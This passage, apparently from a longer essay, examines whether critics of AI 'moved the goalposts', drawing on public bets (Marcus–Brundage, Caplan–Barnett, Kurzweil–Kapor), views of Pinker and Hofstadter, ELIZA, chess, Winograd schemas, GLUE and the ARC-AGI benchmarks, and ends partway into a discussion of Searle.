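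Marcus agreed to the new terms, which look stricter, before anyone had shown that a machine met the 2022 terms, and Brundage accepted them too. Both men also wrote that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, which commits Marcus to that conclusion if a machine achieves them. The bettors made the task on proofs easier after the mathematician Daniel Litt objected to it, limiting it to 20 papers that rely on mathematics already in a computer-readable library. The AI must convert all 20, so a system that succeeded with 95% of such papers would pass only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

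Four of the ten tasks involve writing at length. The judges will check these texts for invented facts and court cases and for literary quality, not for whether readers think a person wrote them, so an obituary that fools every reader would still fail if it gave the wrong birthplace.

Marcus forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of forecasts about that year, judged him correct and thought that AI could perhaps pass only the reading comprehension task. AI improved a great deal during 2026, so that count is out of date, and the bet has another year to run. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, published in November 2026, Marcus (2026) still called language models unreliable, but his main argument was financial. He acknowledged a case that the models were improving but doubted they would improve fast enough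 to justify the trillions invested in them. He dated his financial warnings to August 2023. Because they concern profits, they don't replace his older criterion and have little to do with whether a text reads like a person's.

### Steven Pinker in debate

In 2019, Pinker objected that GPT-2 had no meaning to express. He also complained that it did not keep track of how a sentence began, and so did not consistently end it with the right grammatical agreement.

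Pinker's claim about agreement, which anyone could check by reading the output, did not hold up well. John Seabrook, for example, thought GPT-2 had mastered grammar. In 2022 Pinker discussed GPT-3 and its successors with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in an exchange published on Aaronson's blog. His opening letter did not mention agreement. In it he called GPT-3 "unquestionably awesome" at continuing text and admitted that large networks had refuted his intuitions about what they could do. But he still held that the main purpose of human language is to express and perceive intentions, which GPT-3 was not built to do. He had dropped the objection that failed and kept the one he considered more important. He had not replaced his criterion, since he had never said that good grammar would be enough.

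The debate also directly addressed moving the goalposts. One question was whether larger models would avoid the blunders that Marcus and Ernest Davis had collected. Pinker doubted it but did not rule it out. He added that even if they did, it would not show that people produce language as GPT-3 does or that AGI was near.

He saw the scientific question as how the human mind handles language, and a model's writing as only part of the evidence. Even a flawless essay from a later model would not remove the differences between how models and children learn language. GPT-3 had learned from about half a trillion words, which he equated to 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children become fairly good at speaking after three years. Children also need other people to learn to speak, and hearing children of deaf parents do not learn from radio or television. GPT-3 learned from text alone. A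 half-trained model also does not produce anything like baby talk.

Pinker rejected the idea that Marcus and Davis should stake their case on one benchmark. Scientists studying an open question devise better tests as they learn more. This is a good defense of someone investigating how people speak, but not of a critic who had promised to call a machine's writing human-like if it passed a particular test. Pinker made no such promise, and he said beforehand which successes would not persuade him. The disadvantage of his position is that no page of text, however good, could count heavily against it.

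One of Pinker's observations became outdated quickly. He wrote that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write an article or legal brief, except to show how well it could imitate one, and he attributed this to the program's inability to work from an intention. ChatGPT appeared within months, and scientists were soon using such models to help write their papers. A user who asks for a polite refusal of an invitation gives the model an intention to express. Pinker could reply that the intention is the user's, but the model could still work from it.

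### Douglas Hofstadter's two reversals

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter is the clearest example of someone whose standard changed, although his standard concerned chess. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he in effect made the ability to beat anyone at chess a criterion for general intelligence. He speculated that no program with that ability would be able only to play chess, and that such a program might turn down a game because it preferred to talk about poetry.

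In February 1996 IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, though it lost the match. Hofstadter told *The New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realized it did not. He did not think less of Kasparov, and compared the machine to an airplane, which flies without flapping its wings. Deep Blue did not win a match until 1997, about a year after he spoke, so by the strict definition he had not moved the goalposts. But he gave up the criterion because a machine was about to meet it, and did not restore it afterwards.

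Hofstadter had a sound reason to change his mind about chess. Deep Blue could not discuss poetry, so it was a counterexample to the link he had drawn between chess and general intelligence. According to Scientific American, he has also argued that people redraw the borders of "real intelligence" when machines cross them, to preserve humanity's distinction. He redrew a border himself when he changed his view of chess, but Deep Blue's limits would have justified the change whatever his motive.

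With language models he moved in the opposite direction. In June 2022 he described how he and his colleague David Bender had asked GPT-3 when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, and the model gave a date. Hofstadter took such answers as evidence that it had no idea what it was saying. A year later, after GPT-4's release, he told an interviewer that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He had assumed that machines that could rival human intelligence were very far off, and now feared that they would soon surpass people.

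In the same summer Hofstadter published an essay in *The Atlantic* about a text in which GPT-4, writing in his voice, explained why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He found the text hollow and nothing like him. He is unlikely to have been raising his standards to protect human distinctiveness, because he had also announced that humanity was about to be eclipsed. He judged the machine's abilities separately from the quality of its prose, and in 2023 he became much more impressed by the abilities while still disliking the prose.

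### What researchers expected before GPT-2

In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when AI would be able to do various tasks. About a fifth of those contacted, 352 researchers, replied. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-equipped laboratories could do it within a year of choosing to.

Two of the tasks involved writing. The researchers' combined forecast gave AI an even chance of writing a high-school history essay that would earn high grades and pass a plagiarism check by 2026, then about ten years away, and of writing a novel or short story good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list by 2049. ChatGPT could write passable school essays at the end of 2022, about three years earlier than forecast.

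Respondents to later waves of the survey, in 2022 and 2023, expected an AI-written bestseller more than a decade sooner. The organizers kept the wording of the tasks, so the change is consistent with people correcting their forecasts while keeping the same standard for a good essay or novel. However, the respondents in each wave were largely different people, so the survey can't show whether any one of them had changed their mind. It also asked only when AI would write such things, not whether an essay with high grades would count as human-like or show that its author understood history.

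### Caplan, Barnett and six economics exams

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, gave ChatGPT his labor economics midterm in the winter of 2022–23 and graded it a D. In *AI Bet!*, he reasoned that at least 95% of new technologies fall far short of their promise, and he saw no strong reason to make an exception for AI. Matthew Barnett, who studied AI trends at the research group Epoch AI, disagreed, and they bet $500.

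By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice, which may take each exam once. Caplan will grade the answers as he would a student's. Barnett wins if the AI gets an A or A minus on at least five. If Barnett thinks an exam or its grading is unfair, he can appeal to the economist Alex Tabarrok, who may replace that exam with an older one. Barnett paid his $500 at the start, and Caplan keeps it unless the AI succeeds.

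OpenAI released GPT-4 about two months later. A reader gave it the same midterm, and it scored 73 out of 100, comfortably an A and the fourth-highest mark in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan admitted that he had been wrong to rely on past technologies. He had expected a C that year, a B within three years and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. He considered whether GPT-4 had been trained on his blog post, which included model answers, but knowledgeable friends assured him that it had not.

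Caplan still had some doubt, so he tried a midterm from a new course with no earlier exams. GPT-4 got 74 out of 90, the top score. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, he compared himself to the apostle Thomas, who would not believe in the resurrection until he had touched the wounds. Caplan had asked for the harder test to rule out a specific alternative explanation, and he accepted the result, though asking for it after a machine had passed the first test might look evasive. Barnett had graded the original exam himself in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* and also gave it an A, but he was not yet sure that GPT-4 was good enough to win the bet.

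Caplan did not concede. He thought he still had a 10–15% chance of winning through luck. That is roughly what his new opinion of GPT-4 implies. If an AI has a chance q of an A on each exam, and the exams are independent, Barnett wins with a probability of:

6q⁵(1 − q) + q⁶

If q is 0.5, as Caplan had originally expected for 2029, his chance of losing is 11%. If q is 0.9, it is 89%. In a few months he had gone from being almost certain he would win to being almost certain he would lose, though what an AI had to do had not changed. The exams would not be quite independent, because one person sets and grades them all, but the calculation shows roughly how far his view moved.

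The bet runs until 2029. It concerns economics rather than prose, and a student can get an A with dull sentences. It is useful here because Caplan judged his own bet and gave GPT-4 grades that were likely to cost him money, when he could have marked it down.

### Kapor, Kurzweil and the two-hour interview

Ray Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. This bet is the most relevant to human-like writing, because the computer must convince people in typed conversation that it is human. Kurzweil set out the rules in *A wager on the Turing test* (2002). The proceeds go to the winner's chosen charity.

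Three judges each interview one computer and three people for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of interviews. Judges must not know the human participants, who try to appear as human as possible, and everyone may invent a life story. Each judge then labels every candidate human or machine and ranks the four from least to most human. The computer has to satisfy two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges must label it human.
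- Its median rank must be at least as high as the median ranks of two of the three people.

Suppose one judge ranks the computer second from the bottom and the other two rank it third from the bottom. Its median rank is 3. If the people's medians are 4, 2 and 1, the computer beats two of them and meets the second condition. Narrowly convincing each judge is therefore not enough, because the computer must also rank at least as human as most of the human participants.

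The rules answer only some of the objections to the 2025 Turing tests. Candidates may invent their histories, so nobody could disqualify a model for using a persona prompt. The interview's length is a much greater obstacle. Jones and Bergen's longest games lasted 15 minutes and covered two conversations, so their results don't show how a model would do in a two-hour, one-on-one interview.

With only three judges, luck could also matter. If a machine had a 40% chance of fooling each judge, independently of the others, it would fool at least two of the three in about 35% of trials. The rules require at least three trials per session but do not explain how to combine them. In a three-trial session, this machine would meet the first condition about 73% of the time if one success were enough, but only 28% of the time if it needed two. The ranking condition would lower both figures. A committee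 with one member from each side and a neutral third member has to settle details like this.

The bettors, or the committee if either bettor is unavailable, may change the rules if they prove inconsistent, unfair, unworkable or contrary to Turing's aim of detecting human-level intelligence. The last ground is open to argument, and a committee that shared Jones and Bergen's doubts about whether such conversations measure intelligence might think it justified harder interviews. Kapor has agreed to the present rules, however, and could not easily disown a result reached under them.

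No machine had won the bet for Kurzweil by late 2026. Barnett (2020) posed the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* on the forecasting site Metaculus, and in October 2025 users gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning.

### Sorting the cases

More bettors against AI have conceded or expect to. In March 2025 Litt, the mathematician who helped soften the Marcus–Brundage task on proofs, mocked predictions that AI would automate everyone. The discussion led to a bet on whether AI could write a mathematics paper worthy of a prestigious journal, and Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reported in August 2026 that he had conceded. One of the bettors in a separate bet on slow progress wrote on its Manifold page, *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, that he and his partner would very probably lose. He blamed his "simply too long" timelines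 and his failure to notice that past trends already pointed to defeat.

| Person | Earlier position | Later response | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litt | AI will not write a paper fit for a prestigious mathematics journal (2025) | Conceded the bet in 2026 | Conceded |
| Caplan | AI will not get an A on five of six exams by 2029 (2023) | Said his forecast had failed, but kept the bet | Forecast conceded, bet open |
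| Hofstadter, on language models | Machines that rival human intelligence are far off | Said in 2023 that his beliefs were collapsing | Conceded |
| Hofstadter, on chess | A program that beats everyone will have general intelligence (1979) | Decided that chess does not require thought | Criterion replaced |
| Pinker | Language must express a meaning and an intention (2019) | Held the same view in 2022 | Criterion unchanged |
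| Marcus, on reliability | A model must grasp the world reliably (2020) | Still called models unreliable in 2026 | Criterion unchanged |
| Marcus, on grammar | Good grammar requires operations over variables (2001) | Did not treat GPT-2's grammar as a test of this | Disputed |
| Kapor | No computer will pass a Turing test with two-hour interviews by 2029 (2002) | No result yet | Criterion unchanged |

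The only criterion in the table that was replaced is Hofstadter's about chess, which he gave up more than twenty years before GPT-2. None of the critics of language models had promised to accept a page of good prose as sufficient. Most often, people kept their criterion and either waited for a machine to meet it or admitted that one had met it sooner than they expected.

These people are not typical of the public, or even of critics. Someone who publishes a criterion or bets on it expects others to hold them to it, and a bettor has to find an opponent who accepts the wording. Such people have more to lose by quietly changing their minds, and may get more attention when they concede, as Litt did. A reader might have privately thought in 2018 that no program could write a convincing letter of condolence, and might now say that a program's letter does not count because nobody meant it, but there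 is no record of the earlier view to check.

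## Earlier and parallel cases: chess, word puzzles and test suites

Before 2019, hardly anyone wrote down what they would conclude from a page of good machine prose. Chess matches and standardized tests are better documented because their rules have to be published before a machine can win or pass. This makes it easier to find out who set the criterion, how much they thought success would prove, and whether they said something different afterwards.

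### Where the sayings come from

People usually describe the AI effect with one of a few sayings, including one that the computer scientist Larry Tesler dates to about 1970 in his *CV*. Others, including Douglas Hofstadter in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, quote him as saying that artificial intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet. Tesler says his words were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet", which concerns a human quality rather than the name of a research field. He explained that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they conclude that anything a machine or an animal can do must be something other than intelligence.

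"As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore" is usually credited to John McCarthy, who named the field. Garson O'Toole (2024), in *Quote*, a post to a mailing list on the history of words, found three books that attribute it to him, which is weaker evidence than a text by McCarthy. O'Toole's example is software for factoring polynomials and for integrating and differentiating formulas. It worked so well that the research became part of the study of algorithms. This relabeling did not require anyone to change their mind about intelligence.

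Pamela McCorduck wrote in her history of AI, *Machines Who Think*, that people stop counting a problem as evidence of intelligence once a machine has solved it. She also described an "odd paradox", in which other fields absorb AI's successes and leave its researchers with the unsolved problems. The roboticist Rodney Brooks gave a different explanation. He told *Wired* in 2002 that each piece of intelligence stops seeming magical once researchers work it out, and people then call it just a computation.

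Only Tesler's saying and McCorduck's first point accuse anyone of changing a criterion, and neither names a person who did.

### ELIZA and the effect of an explanation

Brooks's idea was already in print in 1966, when Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT published his chatbot ELIZA. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist who turns the patient's statements into questions. The program searched each message for keywords and applied a template stored with the most important one. Given "It seems that you hate me", it found the pattern "you … me", kept the word in between, and put it into a prepared reply, "What makes you think I hate you". When it found no keyword, it used a stock phrase such as "Please go on".

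Weizenbaum began his paper by observing that a program can dazzle even experienced observers until somebody explains it in plain language, and then "its magic crumbles away". The observer decides he could have written the program himself and moves it from the shelf for intelligent things to the one for curiosities. Weizenbaum said he hoped his paper would change how readers saw ELIZA in the same way.

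The observer in this story never promised to call a program intelligent if it could hold such a conversation. He also learns from the explanation how the program would respond to thousands of other sentences, while his first impression came from a few good replies. For example, anyone who knows the template can predict that "It seems that you refrigerate me" will get the reply "What makes you think I refrigerate you".

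Many of ELIZA's users instead talked to it about intimate matters as if it were a person. Weizenbaum later wrote in *Computer Power and Human Reason* that brief exposure to a simple program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" (quoted in SKMurphy's *Quotes for Entrepreneurs Curated in July 2026*, 2026).

Critics of GPT-2 and GPT-3 often gave a similar explanation, that the program only predicts the next word. This is accurate, but an observer learns much less from it than from Weizenbaum's explanation of ELIZA. Nobody could have used it to work out that GPT-3 would correctly answer how many eyes a giraffe has but answer that a pencil is heavier than a toaster. The explanation therefore gives less reason to reclassify the program from intelligent to a mere curiosity.

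### Chess

Claude Shannon predicted the argument over chess in a 1950 paper on programming a computer to play the game, 47 years before Deep Blue's victory. He noted that people generally believed good chess required thinking, and wrote that a machine that played well would force them either to admit that machines might think or "to further restrict our concept of 'thinking'".

In 1958, Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote an early chess program, said that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Newell and Simon also forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

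The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus ridiculed that forecast in a 1965 report, remarking that no program could yet play even amateur chess. In 1967 Mac Hack, a program from MIT, beat him. His opponents treated the remark as a failed prediction, but he replied that he had only described the programs of the time, and his wording supports him. His main argument was that a good player first sees which part of the board matters, while a program counts through the alternatives. A program that won by counting would not contradict this, but it would show that chess can be won without the human skill he described.

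IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997 by searching through possible moves. A player typically has about 35 legal moves, so there are 35⁶, or about 1.8 billion, ways to play the next six moves, three by each side. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second and could have checked them all in about nine seconds. It also skipped lines of play that could not affect its choice, which let it look much further ahead. It scored the position at the end of each line with a formula that its engineers had tuned with help from grandmasters. It then worked backwards from these scores to choose a move, assuming that each side would play its best move.

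In an introduction to AI for general readers, McCarthy (2007) gave chess programs limited credit because they substituted large amounts of computation for understanding. He compared chess to the fruit fly, which geneticists breed to learn about inheritance, and complained that chess programmers had in effect organized fruit fly races. He expected that researchers who understood human play better could match it with far less computation.

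McCarthy had a good reason for discounting the win. Researchers had chosen chess as a proxy because winning seemed to require abilities that would be useful elsewhere, but a fast search through chess positions does not help a machine hold a conversation or plan a journey. His concern predated 1997. In the 1980s he complained that his field lacked good criteria for deciding whether a program that solved a new problem had made any basic progress.

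A critic who discounts a win because of its method should give more credit when the method changes. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself, beat one of the best conventional programs while examining about 80,000 positions a second, compared with its opponent's 70 million. That is still far more than a person considers, but it was much closer to what McCarthy wanted. He had died in 2011, so we don't know what he would have thought of it. Chess did not become a leading test of intelligence again, probably because researchers had turned to other games and to language.

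Not everyone who had made the strongest claims about chess and intelligence gave them up. Simon, the only one of the three authors still alive in 1997, had argued for decades that computers could think, and Deep Blue did not change his mind. Hofstadter gave up his belief that championship chess required general intelligence a year before Deep Blue won its match.

### Winograd schemas

The Winograd Schema Challenge is the closest parallel to machine writing, because language models defeated it the same year GPT-2 was released. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) tell its history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. The challenge is named after Terry Winograd, who published a pair of sentences in 1972. One reads "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", and the other has "advocated" in place of "feared".

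"They" means the councilmen in the first sentence and the demonstrators in the second. A reader seems to need to know something about why councils refuse permits. In 2010, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed testing machines on many such pairs, using one randomly chosen sentence from each. Simple tricks would fail. For example, a program that always picked the most recently mentioned noun would average 50%, because it would be right for one sentence of every pair and wrong for the other.

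Levesque offered the Winograd Schema Challenge as a better test of understanding than Turing's because it was easy to score and, he thought, hard to cheat. Programs such as Eugene Goostman had won conversation contests by changing the subject or hiding behind a character, which a program can't do with a multiple-choice question. Levesque and his colleagues believed that a machine that could handle the challenge's sentences would have broad common sense. They wrote that human readers should score close to 100%, and that a machine would have to do the same before anyone could claim it had human-level ability.

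At a 2016 Winograd schema contest, no program did much better than chance. The first result clearly above chance, 57.1%, came in 2018, according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023). Scores then rose to 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November.

A language model can take the test without a special component for pronouns. The tester writes the sentence twice, replacing "they" with "the councilmen" in one version and "the demonstrators" in the other. The version to which the model assigns a higher probability counts as its answer. GPT-2 scored about 70% this way. The systems that reached 90% had additional training on large sets of similar puzzles. GPT-3 scored 88% in 2020 without that training, although 132 of the schemas had appeared in its training text in a different format.

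Kocijan and colleagues concluded that success on Winograd schemas does not show that a program has common sense, let alone intelligence. Two of them, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, had developed the challenge with Levesque, and Davis had written most of the original schemas. They had offered a criterion, then rejected the conclusion it was meant to support after machines came close to the required score. This fits the definition of moving the goalposts better than anything in the debate over GPT-2's and GPT-3's prose, though imperfectly, because the machines scored 90% when the criterion required nearly 100%, and Levesque did not co-write the paper that rejected the conclusion.

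The test's rules required that word associations alone should not give away the answer, but this was very hard to check because it depends on which collection of text one searches. In 2019 researchers at the Allen Institute built a larger set of similar puzzles, filtered to remove many such giveaways. The best system they tested scored about 79% on it, against 94% for people. Kocijan and colleagues also named the people who had warned them. In February 2011 Hofstadter told Davis by email that engineers would find "clever tricks" for this one kind of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. The researcher Ed Hovy said that a smart graduate student could probably beat the test, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system to do much better than chance.

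In 2012 another researcher, Craig Boutilier, asked the test's developers whether a program's success would by itself convince them that it was intelligent. It is useful to ask any test's developers this before a machine passes. Hofstadter and Hovy had in effect answered no eight years earlier, so they were not changing their standard when they refused to be impressed in 2019.

### GLUE and SuperGLUE

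A version of the Winograd test was also part of GLUE, a benchmark that researchers at New York University and elsewhere released in 2018. GLUE combined nine language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, into a single score. On the Winograd task, early systems could not beat a program that always gave the most common answer. Within about a year, though, the best systems had passed the human average of 87.1 on GLUE as a whole.

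GLUE had reached saturation, meaning that the best systems scored too high for the benchmark to separate them. Part of the problem is that scores on small tests are imprecise. On the 273 Winograd sentences most researchers used, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way, so two programs that score 90% and 92% may be equally good. As scores approach 100%, any remaining differences may come from a few ambiguous or wrongly marked questions.

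GLUE's makers said it left little room to measure further progress, and in 2019 they replaced it with SuperGLUE, which had eight mostly harder tasks. Systems passed the human average of 89.8 on SuperGLUE in January 2021, less than two years later.

In 2020, GPT-3 scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE, a set of questions about short texts, when given a few dozen examples of each task. That was 18 points below the human score, although untrained readers that year could not tell its news articles from a journalist's. SuperGLUE was published before GPT-3 existed, so anyone arguing in 2020 that the model fell short of human language ability could cite an existing test.

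GLUE's makers offered it as a way to compare methods and had not said that a high score would amount to human understanding, so they broke no promise when it was replaced. But they encouraged people to read scores that way by putting "understanding" in its full name and printing a human score beside the machines' scores.

### The ARC-AGI series

In 2019 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and he designed the ARC-AGI tests around that definition. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The third version consists of small games without instructions, in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal.

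| Version | Released | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | About 5% | About 80%, late 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Early 2025 | 24%, best contest entry of 2025 | 91%, best contest entry of 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% | 81% under standard conditions and 100% with a company's own software, December 2026 |

When OpenAI's model o3 did well on the first version, some researchers called the result a breakthrough and others objected to the test. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Ben Recht, who said there was nothing general about the test and called it "so specific and weird." José Hernández-Orallo, another computer scientist, suspected that the test mainly measured how well a model could read images, since older language models had solved similar puzzles when someone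 described the grids in words. Others pointed to the cost of $30 to $3,000 per puzzle.

The objection about cost is now much weaker. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87% on the second version's public leaderboard using an open-source model on four graphics cards for twelve hours, with no internet access. Critics who rejected o3's result because of its price should accept this one or say what else is missing. Recht's complaint is unaffected, because it is about the strangeness of the puzzles.

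ARC-AGI-3 has also produced a dispute about whether machines have already met the criterion. A score of 100% means finishing every level in no more moves than a typical person needs on a first attempt. Zeng, Wang and colleagues reported in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026) that verified scores were still only 7.8% in July 2026. Running the same model, GPT-5.6, with their own software raised its score on the public games from 13% to 95%. OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official setup had held its model back by discarding its reasoning between moves.

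The test's organizers now publish two kinds of score. Under standard conditions, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, while a company's adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published that September, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under standard conditions and 99.9% with the adapter. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that by December Astra's successor had reached 70.3% and 100%, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led under standard conditions with 81.2%. Standard conditions make it easier to compare companies, but the adapter seems fairer for comparing machines with people, since a person playing a game remembers what they were thinking a move ago.

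Critics who rely on the newest benchmark can find their evidence outdated within weeks. In July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called that model's score of 7.8% "scandalous". About two months later, the best standard score was eight times as high.

The organizers are preparing a fourth version for early 2027, which will test whether machines can come up with new ideas. *Summits and Goalposts*, by the pseudonymous gus1365199, argues that such replacements don't move the goalposts, because each version is based on a new, testable claim about what machines lack. The organizers' statements mostly support this view. They describe the series as a measure of the remaining gap between AI and people, and they acknowledge AI's successes. ARC Prize (2025) put the reasoning systems that beat the first version on a par with the invention of language models, but maintained that general intelligence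 would need new ideas.

Chollet also named a stopping point. After o3's success, he said that general intelligence would have arrived when nobody could think of tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This criterion is demanding, since a single odd weakness would be enough to keep the question open. A low score on a new version is also weak evidence of how machines compare with people overall, because the designers looked for tasks that machines could not do.

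### A test made of failures

Google researchers conducted such a search in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). They began with social media posts that showed leading models making elementary mistakes, then wrote new questions of the same kinds, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The failure also had to look absurd, a requirement they called "shock value".

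The researchers had difficulty finding questions that were easy for people. Four people attempted each of 315 candidate questions, and only 80% of their answers were correct. The researchers dropped questions that more than one person had missed and any that were ambiguous or otherwise flawed. People answered the remaining 136 correctly 91% of the time. Adding three variants of each brought the final test to 544 questions.

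The best five of 18 models, most of them newer than the models used to choose the questions, answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. That is above the human figure, even though the questions were chosen because they tripped up machines and were easy for people. Kelly and colleagues emphasize a stricter measure, which gives credit only if a model answers a question and its three variants correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in all. The top five averaged 86% on this measure.

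If mistakes were independent, a model that was right 98% of the time would answer 16 questions in a row correctly only 72% of the time (0.98¹⁶). The actual figure was higher because the errors were concentrated in certain questions, mostly ones about pictures. People answered each question only once, without variants, so the 86% does not show that models are less reliable than people. All four people were right on 86 of the 136 questions (63%), but having four people answer once each is a different test from having one person answer repeatedly.

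It is reasonable to expect reliability from a machine that will do a job thousands of times, and Gary Marcus was already asking for it in 2020. Kelly and colleagues also accepted that the models could solve nearly all of these questions, so they kept the earlier criterion and added reliability to it. But their method can mislead readers, because a collection of absurd failures will make any system look foolish, just as hand-picked successes made GPT-2 look better than it was.

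### Mathematicians and famous problems

In September 2026, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, published a declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accepted that language models could now solve major open problems in many areas, but they called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding.

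The declaration's timing invites suspicion, since it appeared a week after AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*). But the idea behind it is much older. Collas (2026) quotes the mathematician William Thurston, who wrote in 1994 that "what we are producing is human understanding". Tao had also spoken of the broader goals of mathematics in May, in the Simons Foundation's *AI Will Be Top of Mind at ICM, Math's Biggest Conference* (2026).

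The signatories wrote that solving a famous problem had been "a certain sign of new insights and interesting methods", which other mathematicians would then discuss, simplify and eventually put into textbooks. A machine can now produce the solution without anyone going through that process, so a correct solution is weaker evidence that people have understood something. Similarly, once GPT-3 could give sensible answers about giraffes, such answers were no longer useful evidence that a human had written them.

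In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agreed that understanding matters more than results, but pointed out that universities and journals had spent decades rewarding results. He wrote that it would be strange to build such institutions and then blame machines for being efficient at what they reward. His objection is strong because it compares what mathematicians said with what they did. Thurston's sentence shows that some of them held the higher standard of understanding in 1994, but hiring committees were counting papers.

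Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, defended AI and predicted that the medalists' objections would look worse over time. Yet he also suggested that if machines solve celebrated problems, people will have learned that the problems never required exceptional human ingenuity, only enough computing power. Hofstadter said much the same about chess in 1996. Someone who admires AI and has no wish to protect human pride can therefore still think less of a task after a machine succeeds at it.

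The declaration was about what mathematics is for, and its signatories did not deny that the machines were intelligent. It is more like complaining that nobody put effort into a machine-written article than claiming that the article doesn't read as if a person wrote it.

### Four patterns

These cases follow four patterns, which people often group as the AI effect. A person retracts an earlier statement only in the first pattern. *Humanity's First Exam* fits none of the four, because its makers added a requirement and kept the old ones.

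| Pattern | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion retracted by its author | Winograd schemas; Hofstadter on chess | Two of the challenge's developers decided in 2022 that success did not show common sense. Hofstadter gave up his view in 1996, just before a machine won a championship match. |
| Test retired by its makers | GLUE; the first two ARC-AGI versions | High scores left too little room to measure progress, so the makers released harder tests and acknowledged the results. |
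| Attention moving elsewhere | Chess after 1997; software for algebra and calculus | Researchers took up other problems, and the solved ones became ordinary computing. |
| Criterion nobody had firmly held | ELIZA's conversations; famous problems in mathematics | People had treated success as a sign of something else, without promising that it would be enough when a machine achieved it. |

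## Is changing the standard a fault?

In 2022 two of the researchers who had developed the Winograd schemas as a test of common sense decided that passing it proved little. They had changed their standard, but that alone does not mean they did anything wrong. People who accuse others of moving the goalposts usually mean that the change was a fault, and their accusation depends on four premises:

1. A person or group held that passing a certain test is enough to show some quality, such as understanding.
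2. A machine passed the test.
3. The same person or group now denies that the machine has the quality.
4. They have no reason for dropping the test except that a machine passed it.

If all four are true, they changed the standard in bad faith or by mistake.

The second and third premises are claims about what happened, and either can be false. Hand-picked samples like GPT-2's unicorn story do not clearly pass a test of coherent prose, and people who ask for a harder test may still accept the earlier result, as Clark and colleagues did with GPT-3. The first and fourth premises are harder to settle because they depend on what a test can prove and when people should stop trusting it.

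### What passing was supposed to prove

If one commentator made a remark in 2018 and a different commentator contradicted it in 2020, neither broke a promise, because commentators as a group don't hold a single view.

Even a single critic may have meant a test only as a minimum requirement. A driving examiner who turns away people who can't read a number plate has not promised a license to everyone who can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* notes that Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti treated Turing's test this way in 2020. In their view, a machine that fails is not intelligent, but passing does not show that a machine is. Gary Marcus was likewise looking for failures when he gave GPT-2 a sum about frogs.

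Critics are still partly to blame for the confusion. When they say "It can't even add up frogs", they persuade people partly by implying that being able to add up frogs would be significant.

Passing a test can also make a conclusion more likely without proving it. Suppose a critic thinks there is a 10% chance that a program understands what it writes. The critic expects a program with understanding to pass a certain test 95% of the time, and one without it to pass 5% of the time. A pass should raise the critic's estimate to about 68%. The critic can reasonably keep doubting that the program understands, but would be wrong to dismiss the result.

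### Three arguments against judging by behavior

Some philosophers rejected the first premise long before GPT-2, arguing that no test of outward behavior could be enough. Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) responded to programs that Roger Schank's group at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. Given a story about a man who storms out of a restaurant because his hamburger is burned, such a program could answer that he did not eat it, though the story never says so. Some researchers concluded that the program understood the story.

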